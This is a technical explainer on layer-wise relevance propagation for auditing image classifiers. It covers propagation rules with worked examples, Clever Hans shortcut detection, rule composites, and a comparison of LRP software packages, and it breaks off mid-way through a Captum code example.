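# Layer-wise relevance propagation tools: computing, clustering and inspecting explanations of neural network predictions

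## Relevance maps and how they are used to audit a classifier

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It takes the network's score for one class, say "horse", and divides it among the pixels of the image. Each pixel gets a number, positive if the pixel counted towards "horse" and negative if it counted against it. These numbers form a relevance map, which is called a heatmap when drawn in colour. People use relevance maps to audit classifiers, which means checking whether a model relies on the features its users have in mind, such as the animal, or on something that often appears alongside them, such as a photographer's watermark.

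Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for neural networks and an older family of image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) added Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. SpRAy clusters the relevance maps of many images to find the distinct strategies behind a model's predictions. Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021) presented three software packages, Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy, in a June 2021 preprint, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence). PLOS ONE published the expanded, peer-reviewed version under the same title on 2 January 2026 (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026). Wojciech Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller are co-authors of all four works,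 so most of the evidence below comes from the people who developed the method.

### From pixels to a class score

A neural network for images is a stack of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which serves as input to the next layer. In a dense layer, every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only those from a small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the layer can detect a pattern wherever it occurs in the image. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs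 with the correct labels of many example images and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

VGG-16 is a convolutional network with sixteen layers of weights that often serves as a test case in this literature. Its input is usually an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, or 150,528 numbers in total. The last layer has 1,000 neurons, one for each class in the standard version of ImageNet, a large benchmark collection of labelled photographs. Each of these neurons outputs a score for its class, which can be any real number.

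Users usually see probabilities rather than raw scores. A final operation called softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The probability of "horse" therefore rises when the score for "cow" falls, even if the horse score stays the same. This dependence is unhelpful when explaining "horse", so LRP normally starts from the score before softmax. For example, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) remove any final softmax layer before applying LRP in *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*.

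### What an attribution measures

An attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. For a linear model, the choice of score is largely uncontroversial, because the output is a sum of weights times input values (plus the bias), and each product is the contribution of its input. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers have proposed many ways to extend the idea to them.

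The most direct method is occlusion, which involves covering part of the image, running the network again and recording how far the score falls. The result is easy to understand, but the method requires one run of the network for every patch and can mislead when features are redundant. If a photograph has the same watermark in two corners and either one is enough for the model, covering either one alone may barely lower the score, so both look unimportant.

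Gradients take less computation. The gradient is the list of slopes of the class score with respect to each input value, and a single backward pass through the network, like those used in training, computes them all. But slopes measure how the score changes. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a gradient map for a car detector shows "what makes this image more/less a car", whereas the auditor wanted to know what makes it a car. In an example from *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), the gradient method marks stretches of empty street in a photograph of a scooter as highly sensitive, while the LRP map is much less noisy. This kind of evidence calls for some caution, because people know that empty street is irrelevant to scooters, but a model might have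 learned otherwise. The same paper therefore also disturbs the regions that each method ranks highest and compares how far the score drops. LRP does better on this test.

LRP also works backward through the network, but what it passes from layer to layer is the score itself. Suppose that an output neuron without a bias receives three inputs with the values 2, 1 and 0, and that its weights are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.9. Its output is

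0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

In the simplest form of LRP each input receives as its relevance exactly what it brought in:

1.2 + (−0.2) + 0 = 1.

The first input supports the output, the second opposes it, and the third contributes nothing because its value is zero. The gradient instead ranks the third input highest, at 0.9, because the slopes are the weights. That ranking makes sense as a measure of how the output would change if someone switched the third input on.

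Conservation is the requirement that the relevances add up to the amount being divided. In a deep network it applies at every step. Each neuron distributes its relevance over the neurons that fed it, and each neuron in the layer below adds up the shares it receives, so the total in every layer equals the class score. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where current enters at one end and splits at each junction without loss. In the input layer, every colour value of every pixel has a relevance, and adding a pixel's three relevances gives one number for the pixel. Because these numbers are shares of one total, an auditor can add them up over a region to find, for example, how much of the "horse" score comes from the pixels showing the horse.

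However, conservation alone does not determine how much relevance each input receives. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. With the numbers above, the three inputs would receive about 0.86, 0.14 and 0. These also add up to 1, but the second input, which lowered the output, now counts as supporting it. Strictly speaking, then, LRP is a set of constraints that many formulas satisfy. The formula for a given layer is its propagation rule, and the auditor has to choose one. Some popular rules relax conservation slightly to produce cleaner maps.

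### Why single maps are not enough

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (Beran, 2012) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was right only when the questioner knew the answer and gave it away through posture and tension. A classifier shows Clever Hans behaviour, or takes a shortcut, when it relies on an artefact, which is an image feature that occurs with a class in the data without belonging to it.

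In the standard example, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which about a fifth of the horse pictures carry a small tag naming their source. Both models did very well on the test images. The heatmaps of the deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those of the Fisher vector classifier, an older design, highlighted the tag in the lower left corner. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures considerably weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pictures came from the same collection and also contained the tags.

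Someone could have found that tag by checking heatmaps by hand. If a feature appears in a fifth of a class's images, a random sample of twenty heatmaps has only about a 1 per cent chance of missing it (0.8 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.01). If the feature appears in one image in a hundred, the chance of missing it is 82 per cent. Checking every heatmap is hardly practical either, because ImageNet has more than a million training images. Viewing a million heatmaps at five seconds each would take almost 1,400 hours, or about 35 working weeks.

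A person may also see an artefact in a heatmap and not recognise it. The deep network in the horse study accepts only square images, so the researchers padded the others at the borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, which went unnoticed in a manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed it only after clustering the maps.

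Averaging the maps of a class does not help much, because it hides differences between images. Among the ship pictures in the same study, the wheelhouse matters in one, the sails in another and the bow in a third. The average heatmap shows only that ships tend to be in the middle of the picture. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* reported in 2016 that most relevance for the aeroplane class fell inside the box around the aeroplane, so context did not seem to matter. Three years later, the padding artefact was found in the same class. The two findings may concern different networks, but they could both be true of one network, because the average relevance for a class can fall mostly inside the box even when a minority of its images depend on the border.

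Local explanations cover one prediction, while global methods describe a model as a whole. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) observe in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that global methods can only measure a model's response to features that somebody already suspects, so they are of little use for finding artefacts that nobody has thought of. In dataset-wide analysis, a program instead computes a local map for every image and groups similar maps, and a person then looks at a handful of groups. Small groups far from the rest deserve attention first, because they may reflect a strategy that the model learned for just a few training images.

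Someone still has to decide what counts as an artefact. Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release about the horse study, describes a model that recognised trains by the rails and ships by the water around them. Rails do go with trains, so whether relying on them is a fault depends on where the model will be used. The judgement tends to be clearer in medicine. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of January 2026, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the features that medical imaging models exploit. No one knows how common such shortcuts are overall. The press release quotes Müller as finding it conceivable that half of all AI systems in use rely on them, but it gives no count.

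### The order of work

An audit starts with the choice of rules and ends with a corrected model, and the three packages cover the steps in between. Zennit computes attributions for models in PyTorch, a widely used Python library for neural networks. CoRelAy builds analysis pipelines that embed and cluster the resulting maps. Embedding a map means representing it by a few numbers, often two so it can be plotted as a point. ViRelAy is a web application that displays those points next to the images and their heatmaps.

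| Step | What the auditor does | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a propagation rule for each layer | Zennit |
| 2 | Compute a relevance map for each image | Zennit |
| 3 | Test whether the maps agree with the model's behaviour | A separate package such as Quantus |
| 4 | Cluster the maps, usually class by class | CoRelAy |
| 5 | Inspect the clusters alongside the images | ViRelAy |
| 6 | Confirm a suspected shortcut by changing images | The auditor's own code |
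| 7 | Correct the model or the data | The model's training code |

The third step is easy to skip. In the workflow that Anders and colleagues draw in the 2026 paper, the maps go straight from Zennit into the cluster analysis, and they mention Quantus only as a related tool for evaluating explanations. But a clustering algorithm will group any maps it receives, so if the rules suit the network badly, the clusters may reflect peculiarities of the maps and reveal little about the model. The plot will not show that this has happened.

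Step 6 is needed because a cluster is only grounds for suspicion. Pictures with the same watermark may also show the same kind of animal from the same angle, and the heatmap alone may not show which of these features the model uses. In the horse example, cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari showed that the model relied on the tag. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. When Anders and colleagues checked the 20 ImageNet classes that their 2019 method ranked as least suspicious, they still found occasional candidates for shortcuts.

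The obvious way to correct the model is to delete the affected images and retrain from scratch, but this discards everything else the model could have learned from them, and retraining a large network may take a lot of computation. The 2019 preprint proposes two alternatives. One adds the artefact to images of the other classes as well and continues training, so that the artefact no longer indicates the class. The other keeps the weights unchanged and inserts an operation into the network that suppresses the artefact's signal. This second method needs little or no training, but it assumes that the network encodes the artefact separately from everything it should keep.

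## Choosing a propagation rule for each layer

Anders and colleagues define eight propagation rules in the 2026 paper, each of which divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs differently. For the same network and image, one rule can produce a speckled, two-colour heatmap and another a smooth, single-colour one, so an auditor needs to know what each rule does before interpreting a heatmap.

A single neuron can show how the rules differ. It has three inputs, A, B and C, with activations 2, 1 and 1, weights 1, 1 and −2, and no bias. The contributions (activation times weight) are 2, 1 and −2, which add to 1. The neuron's relevance is also 1.

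In the formulas, aᵢ and wᵢ are the activation and weight of input i, b is the bias, and z is the sum of all contributions plus the bias. R is the neuron's relevance and Rᵢ is the share that goes to input i. A raised plus sign keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, and a raised minus sign does the reverse.

### Rules for hidden layers

LRP-0 divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions:

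Rᵢ = aᵢwᵢ / z × R

This gives A a relevance of 2, B 1 and C −2. If the inputs were pixels, a heatmap would show A and C in opposite colours of equal intensity. The shares add up to 1, but their absolute values add up to 5, so a relevance of 1 has become larger positive and negative amounts that mostly cancel. The effect is stronger when z is small. If C's activation rises to 1.45, z falls to 0.1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 20, 10 and −29.

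The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the divisor, with the same sign as z:

Rᵢ = aᵢwᵢ / (z + ε × sign(z)) × R

With ε = 0.25, the divisor is 1.25 and the shares are 1.6, 0.8 and −1.6. They add up to 0.8, so 0.2 of the relevance is lost. For this neuron alone, the heatmap would look the same but paler. Across a whole layer, the pattern changes, because a neuron with z = 10 loses about 2 per cent of its relevance and one with z = 0.1 loses 71 per cent. Relevance shrinks most where contributions nearly cancel, which makes the map sparser and less noisy, but the pixel relevances no longer add up to the class score. Anders and colleagues give 0.01 as a typical value, but the effect depends on the size of ε relative to z, so the same setting can be negligible in one network and drastic in another.

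The gamma rule keeps negative contributions but gives positive ones more weight:

Rᵢ = aᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) / (b + γb⁺ + Σₖ aₖ(wₖ + γwₖ⁺)) × R

Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive weights. The contributions become 4, 2 and −2, and dividing by their sum gives 1, 0.5 and −0.5. These still add up to 1, so relevance is conserved. C still appears in the opposing colour, but half as strongly as A. The values are less extreme than under LRP-0, but the map understates the evidence against the class.

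The divisor can also come close to zero when γ is too small, as Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) point out in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. This cannot happen to an active ReLU neuron unless z is tiny, because z is positive and the rule only adds to it. With other activation functions, neurons with negative sums can carry relevance. For example, if C's activation were 2, the contributions would be 2, 1 and −4, and γ = 1/3 would make the divisor exactly zero.

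As γ grows, the result approaches the z-plus rule, which drops negative contributions altogether:

Rᵢ = aᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖ⁺ × R

The shares are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A heatmap would be smooth and in one colour, but C would look like a pixel that had no effect, even though it cancelled all of A's contribution. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) describes using this rule in every hidden layer as an alternative default in computer vision, with the advantage of having no parameter to set. Some packages list the same procedure as a separate method called Excitation Backprop.

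The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately and then combines the results:

Rᵢ = (α × (aᵢwᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ(aₖwₖ)⁺ − β × (aᵢwᵢ)⁻ / Σₖ(aₖwₖ)⁻) × R, with α − β = 1

For α = 2 and β = 1, A gets 4/3, B gets 2/3 and C gets −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula becomes z-plus. The auditor can decide how much opposing evidence the heatmap shows, but the amount no longer depends on how strong that evidence is. C is the only input with a negative contribution, so with β = 1 it would get −1 even if it contributed −0.01.

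Settings for this rule are easy to copy wrongly, because the sign of β differs between papers. Montavon and colleagues write α = 2, β = 1, as above. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) puts a plus sign between the two terms and requires α + β = 1, so the equivalent setting is α = 2, β = −1. The 2026 paper uses the minus sign from the first convention with the condition α + β = 1 from the second, and recommends β = −1. Taken literally, this gives shares of 4/3, 2/3 and +1, which triples the total and counts the input that opposed the neuron as supporting it.

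### Rules for the first layers

The flat rule gives every one of a neuron's n inputs the same share:

Rᵢ = R / n

Here each input gets 1/3. On a heatmap, the relevance spreads evenly over the whole area the neuron receives input from. Using the rule in more layers makes the map coarser, so auditors can use it to control resolution. The rule makes no sense in a dense layer, where it would spread the relevance evenly over all the inputs. The formula printed in the 2026 paper divides by the number of neurons in the upper layer, which in this example would give each input the full relevance of 1. Kohlbrenner and colleagues divide by the number of inputs, as conservation requires.

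The w-squared rule uses the weights and leaves out the activations:

Rᵢ = wᵢ² / Σₖ wₖ² × R

The shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. C now gets the most relevance, with a positive sign, because its weight is the largest. The rule suits first layers whose inputs can take any real value, but in this step the map shows where the weights are large, regardless of the pixel values.

Pixels have a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value h, and the box rule takes these limits into account:

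Rᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻) / Σₖ(aₖwₖ − lₖwₖ⁺ − hₖwₖ⁻) × R

Suppose all three inputs can range from 0 to 2. The terms are 2 for A, 1 for B and −2 + 4 = 2 for C, so the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The rule measures A and B from their minimum and C from its maximum. C could have lowered the sum by 4 but lowered it by only 2, and the difference counts as support. A neuron with positive relevance therefore never gives a pixel negative relevance under this rule. Unlike LRP-0, the rule can also give relevance to a pixel whose value is zero. After the usual normalisation, zero is roughly the average colour of the training images, so LRP-0 could leave a mid-grey object out of the map. The input limits have to match the normalisation, or shares can become negative.

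### Why LRP-0 equals gradient times input

Gradient times input is an older attribution method that multiplies each input value by the slope of the class score with respect to that input. In a ReLU network it gives the same map as LRP-0 in every layer. To see why, write f for the class score and suppose that the relevance of some neuron j equals its activation times the slope of f with respect to that activation:

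Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ

This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the slope is 1. If neuron j is active, the ReLU has left its sum unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ. LRP-0 then passes the following share to input i:

(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × zⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ = aᵢ × wᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ

The sum zⱼ cancels, and inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on. Adding up the shares from all active neurons gives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼ × ∂f/∂aⱼ. By the chain rule, that sum is the slope of f with respect to aᵢ, so the relation also holds one layer further down. Repeating this step layer by layer shows that it holds for the pixels.

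The result means that LRP-0 on its own adds nothing to a standard gradient computation. The noise in such maps usually comes from the gradient, which in deep networks can change abruptly between neighbouring pixels, a problem known as gradient shattering. The result also shows that the split into 20, 10 and −29 is not the usual source, because a neuron's relevance shrinks together with its sum. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that LRP-0 works well for shallower networks but produces overly complex maps for deep ones. Using the epsilon rule in every layer hardly helps, and the same study left it out of the results table because its scores were identical to those of LRP-0.

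When a neuron has a bias, LRP-0 assigns part of the relevance to it. If the example neuron has a bias of 1, then z = 2. With the neuron's relevance still at 1, LRP-0 gives A 0.5 × 2 = 1, B 0.5 and C −1, which add up to 0.5. The other half goes to the bias and is missing from the map, because the bias is not part of the image. An implementation can preserve the total by leaving the bias out of the divisor, which returns the shares to 2, 1 and −2. But the inputs then receive relevance that came from the bias, and the map no longer equals gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restrict the equivalence to ReLU networks without biases, where the two divisors are the same. If a network has biases and the pixels of a map do not add up to the class score, an auditor should check the biases before suspecting a bug.

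### Deep Taylor decomposition

The first LRP rules were heuristics. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) showed how to derive some of them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value at a reference point plus, for each input, the slope times the distance from that point. Each input's term is a natural candidate for its attribution. Finding a good reference image for a whole network is intractable, so deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately, which is much simpler.

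For a ReLU neuron without a bias, the method treats the relevance as the neuron's output times a constant c. Expanding it around a reference point ã gives

R = R(ã) + Σᵢ c × wᵢ × (aᵢ − ãᵢ)

If all reference activations are zero and the neuron has no bias, its output there is zero, and so is R(ã). The ReLU has a kink at this point, so the expansion uses the slope on the active side. Input i then receives c × wᵢ × aᵢ. Since R = c × z, c is R / z, and the share is aᵢwᵢ / z × R, which is LRP-0. With a bias, the neuron's output at zero activations may not be zero, and the bias receives its own share, as before.

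Other reference points lead to other rules. For the example neuron they are easy to work out:

| Rule | Reference point for (A, B, C) | Neuron's output there | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2, 1, −2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.25 | (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 1.6, 0.8, −1.6 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (1, 0.5, 0.75) | 0 | 1, 0.5, −0.5 |
| z-plus | (1.33, 0.67, 1) | 0 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
| w-squared | (1.83, 0.83, 1.33) | 0 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
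| Box, limits 0 and 2 | (1.6, 0.8, 1.2) | 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

Relevance is missing in the epsilon row because the neuron still outputs 0.2 at the reference point, and the expansion does not assign that amount to any input. The w-squared rule uses the closest point at which the output is zero as its reference. The z-plus rule restricts the search for such a point to non-negative activations, and the box rule restricts it to the allowed range of pixel values.

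Anders and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that deep Taylor decomposition does not yield the flat rule, and that it yields the alpha-beta rule only for α = 1 and β = 0. The flat rule does not follow because it gives a full share of relevance to an input with a weight of zero, whose Taylor term is always zero. With α = 2 and β = 1, the alpha-beta rule assigns C a relevance of −1 even if C's activation is only 0.005. This would require a reference activation of about −1.5 for C, which no ReLU neuron in the layer below can output.

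The derivation does not prove that a map is correct. The factor c in fact depends on the activations, and someone has to choose the reference points. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lists LRP and gradient times input among the methods with an implicit baseline, meaning one set by the method rather than the user. An auditor who chooses a rule therefore also chooses the baseline against which the network's response is measured, usually without seeing it.

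### Why different layers get different rules

Early applications used one rule for the whole network, and the best setting depended on the network. Montavon and colleagues reported in 2017 that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. The bounds that Binder and colleagues later derived fit this observation. For β > 0, the total positive relevance t layers below the output can reach 2^(t − 1) · (1 + β)^t times the initial relevance. With β = 1 and sixteen layers, this bound is about two billion times the initial relevance, while with β = 0 it equals the initial relevance at any depth. Real maps need not approach the bound, but a positive β allows large amounts of relevance of opposite signs to build up with depth.

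Using z-plus in every layer avoids this growth but can make explanations for different classes look alike. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use VGG-16 to classify a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, and explain each class in turn. Under z-plus, both explanations highlight much the same areas. Neurons for different animals share many positive inputs, and the negative inputs often distinguish the classes, so a rule that drops negative inputs near the output highlights whatever activates the network in general. Explanations from this rule family also change little when a model's upper layers are randomised, which Binder and colleagues link to the rules' independence from the size of the weights. The alpha-beta rule also assumes positive values, so a negative class score at the output can reverse the sign of the entire map.

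These problems led researchers to combine rules. A composite assigns a rule to each layer, and the usual reasoning behind it comes from a 2019 overview by Montavon and other LRP developers, which Anders and colleagues summarise in the 2026 paper. The layers near the output have relatively few neurons, so a single neuron is likely to take part in several concepts. LRP-0 works well there because it stays close to the function that the network computes. In the middle layers, the stacking of many layers and the sharing of weights in convolutions produce spurious attributions, which the epsilon rule filters out. Near the input, a feature such as an edge or a patch of fur covers many pixels, so attributing it to a single pixel means little. The gamma rule spreads the relevance more evenly over the feature, which makes the heatmap easier to read. The first layer receives pixels instead of ReLU activations,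 so it needs the box rule or another input rule.

The 2026 paper is inconsistent about where to use gamma. Its list of recommendations places the rule in convolutional layers "close to the output", but the reason it gives concerns lower layers. It also recommends a composite called EpsilonGammaBox, which applies epsilon to the dense layers at the end of the network, the box rule to the first convolutional layer and gamma to the other convolutional layers. In their 2019 preprint, Anders and colleagues call gamma suitable for lower-layer convolutions and use it in the intermediate layers, between epsilon near the output and the box rule near the input. Gamma therefore belongs in the convolutional layers below the dense ones, and "close to the output" is probably a mistake.

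### Evidence for composites

By 2019 many papers used composites, but the argument for them was based on how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the difference composites made. Their composite used epsilon or LRP-0 in the dense layers, alpha-beta in the convolutional layers and, in some versions, the flat rule in the first layer. They tested it with CaffeNet on about 10,000 images from PASCAL VOC 2007 and with VGG-16 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet.

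Both collections include boxes around the objects. The researchers computed the share of positive relevance that fell inside the box of the class in question. They also multiplied this share by the ratio of image area to box area, because relevance is less likely to fall inside a small box. A map that spreads relevance evenly over the image scores 1 on this weighted measure. In the table, "small boxes" cover at most a quarter of the image. Guided Backprop is a gradient method that passes only positive gradients back through active ReLU neurons.

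| Method | PASCAL VOC, weighted score | PASCAL VOC, share in small boxes | ImageNet, weighted score | ImageNet, share in small boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even map | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 13% |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 2.13 | 24% | 1.35 | 24% |
| z-plus in all layers | 1.49 | 16% | 1.61 | 31% |
| Guided Backprop | 1.94 | 21% | 1.64 | 31% |
| Composite, α = 1, no flat rule | 2.66 | 31% | 1.70 | 35% |
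| Composite, α = 2, flat rule in first layer | 2.72 | 31% | 1.90 | 40% |

Applied uniformly, LRP-0 does better than z-plus on PASCAL VOC but worse on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute LRP-0's poor result on ImageNet to the greater depth of VGG-16, and z-plus's poor result on PASCAL VOC to images with several kinds of object, all of which it tends to highlight. Both composites beat every uniform rule in the table on both datasets.

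The results are much weaker evidence for the exact settings. On PASCAL VOC, adding the flat rule raises the weighted score for α = 2 from 2.48 to 2.72 but lowers it for α = 1 from 2.66 to 2.60. Without the weighting, the α = 1 version without the flat rule scores 53.9 per cent, slightly above the overall winner's 53.2 per cent. On ImageNet, the unweighted shares are nearly equal, at 71.4 per cent for the best composite and 71.0 per cent for Guided Backprop, because many objects fill most of the picture and almost any map lands on them.

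A bigger problem for audits is that the test gives high scores to maps that highlight the object, which assumes that the model relies on the object. The researchers checked this assumption by painting over either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, but PASCAL VOC also contains the horse tags and the blue padding. When a model relies on a tag outside the box, an accurate map scores lower than a misleading one that highlights the horse. Localisation is therefore reasonable evidence that composites reduce noise and separate classes better, but weak evidence that they reveal shortcuts. Samek, Binder and Lapuschkin, who all worked on the original method, co-wrote the study.

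The composite soon spread to other fields. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) compares methods for geoscience and includes the composite both with and without the flat rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests uniform and mixed configurations, and the box, w-squared and flat rules for the input layer.

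The supplement to the conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent tests of the parameters, using 1,000 ImageNet images and three newer networks: ResNet-50, EfficientNetV2-S and SwinV2-T, a transformer. The researchers removed the most relevant parts of each image first and tracked the effect on the model. The maps became less faithful when β was too high or γ too low. For one SwinV2 example, a picture of a tricycle, they label γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as appropriate. In the example neuron, γ = 1,000 gives shares of about 0.667, 0.334 and −0.001, almost the same as z-plus. The tests compare sensible values with extreme ones and do not compare composites with each other. They suggest that a γ that works for one architecture may be far from appropriate for another.

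For a network like VGG-16, EpsilonGammaBox is a sensible starting point. It applies epsilon to the three dense layers, the box rule to the first convolutional layer, and gamma to the other twelve. An auditor who suspects a small watermark should not use the flat rule in several layers, since it would blur the mark into its surroundings. Z-plus is a poor choice for finding features that count against a class, because it hides them. For summing relevance over regions, ε should stay small so that little of the total is lost. It also helps to compute maps for a few dozen images with a second composite, because a pattern that appears with only one composite may well come from the rules. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report the assumptions behind an attribution with the result. For LRP, this means saving the rule and parameter values of every layer with the maps.

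## Choosing a software package

A composite such as EpsilonGammaBox needs software that can apply different rules to different layers, but many packages offer only LRP-0 or the epsilon rule. For image classifiers, the main candidates are Zennit and Captum, which both work with PyTorch, and iNNvestigate, which works with TensorFlow and Keras.

### How the packages came about

The LRP Toolbox, an early package, implements several recommended rules and has versions for Matlab, Python and Caffe, a deep learning framework. According to Anders and colleagues, Caffe was discontinued in 2018 and the toolbox is no longer actively maintained. The Matlab and Python versions use their own network formats, so an auditor would first have to rebuild a PyTorch or Keras model in one of them. The toolbox is mainly useful for reproducing early LRP results.

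Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) published iNNvestigate because explanation methods were laborious to compare without reference implementations. It provides gradients, Guided Backprop, deep Taylor decomposition and LRP through one interface. Captum, a general explanation library for PyTorch, first included LRP in version 0.4, announced in September 2021 (Meta AI, 2021). Meta added it in collaboration with the Technical University of Berlin, where several of the method's developers work. These developers also produced the toolbox, iNNvestigate and Zennit, so agreement between packages is not fully independent evidence that an implementation is correct.

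Anders and colleagues list two more Python packages and mark both as unmaintained. DeepExplain, for TensorFlow and Keras, implements only the epsilon rule. TorchRay, for PyTorch, has no method called LRP but includes Excitation Backprop, which is the z-plus rule under another name.

### Features, licences and releases

| | Zennit | Captum | iNNvestigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch 2.3 or later | TensorFlow 2 with Keras; latest version supports 2.14 |
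| LRP rules | Epsilon, gamma, alpha-beta, z-plus, flat, w-squared, box | At least epsilon, gamma, and alpha-beta with α = 1, β = 0 | Common LRP rules and deep Taylor decomposition |
| Different rules for different layers | Yes, through composites | Yes, but the user sets them by hand | Yes, through built-in presets |
| Automatic rewriting of models | Yes, through canonizers | No | No canonizers; a helper function removes softmax |
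| Licence | LGPL, version 3 or later | BSD, 3-clause | BSD, 2-clause |
| Latest release | 1.0.0, about August 2025 | 0.9.0, between December 2025 and May 2026 | 2.1.2, by early 2024 |

The licences matter mostly to people who distribute software, so an auditor who runs it in-house can ignore the differences between them. Both BSD licences allow almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays in place. The LGPL also allows closed-source programs to use Zennit as a library, but anyone who distributes a modified Zennit has to make the modified source code available under the same licence.

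A long gap between releases does not prove that developers have abandoned a package. Ecosyste.ms' *zennit* listed the latest release as about two years old in April 2025, and Cloudsmith's *zennit* listed a newer version, 1.0.0, as about four months old that December. It is less clear whether iNNvestigate is still being developed. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of innvestigate* listed version 2.1.2 as more than two years old in March 2026. The developers had last changed the code in April 2025, and the project had 61 open issues that September.

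Captum has by far the most users. Cloudsmith counted about 60,000 downloads a week for Captum in December 2025 and about 1,000 for Zennit. However, Captum covers many methods, so its download count does not measure how many people use its LRP code and would notice a mistake there.

Packages also exist for Julia and R. Julia-XAI's *API Reference* documents the LRP-0, epsilon and gamma rules, and the software applies one rule per layer. For layer types without a dedicated implementation, it uses automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in training. The documentation for the R package innsight, *Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)*, describes LRP-0 (called "simple") and the epsilon rule. With either package, users can avoid converting a model to Python, but they should check the date of its latest release first.

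### What Captum supports

In the 2026 paper, Anders and colleagues list the epsilon rule as Captum's only LRP rule and enter "None" for assigning rules to layers. Captum's own pages contradict both entries. According to Captum's *LRP*, a user can give any layer its own rule by setting the layer's `rule` attribute, and layers without one get a default. Captum also has rules besides epsilon. FoXAI, a separate explanation package, imports a gamma rule from it, and a user report on GitHub discusses its alpha-beta rule for α = 1 and β = 0. The `rule` attribute was already in Captum's source code in December 2025, a month before the paper appeared.

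Anders and colleagues write that applying current LRP recommendations in Captum takes a lot of work, which is still a fair complaint. Captum has no ready-made composites or canonizers. It treats batch normalisation, which rescales activations, as a separate layer with its own epsilon rule, whereas Zennit can merge it into the neighbouring layer. Captum's gamma and epsilon rules are in a part of the code whose name starts with an underscore, which in Python marks internal code that may change without notice. The three rules above do not include the box rule, so an auditor who wants EpsilonGammaBox would probably have to write that rule.

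The Captum source code of December 2025 has a more serious problem. Captum deletes the rules from all layers after each call, so the next call uses epsilon, without a warning, for every layer type that has a default. If an auditor assigns gamma to the convolutional layers once and then processes 1,300 images in batches of 32, the first 32 maps will use gamma and the other 1,268 will use epsilon. A later cluster analysis might well separate those 32 images from the rest, and the auditor could mistake the group for a prediction strategy.

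The solution is to assign the rules again before every call:

```python
import torch
from captum.attr import LRP
from captum.attr._utils.lrp_rules import GammaRule

for images, labels in loader:
    for layer in model.modules():
        if isinstance(layer, torch.nn.Conv2d):
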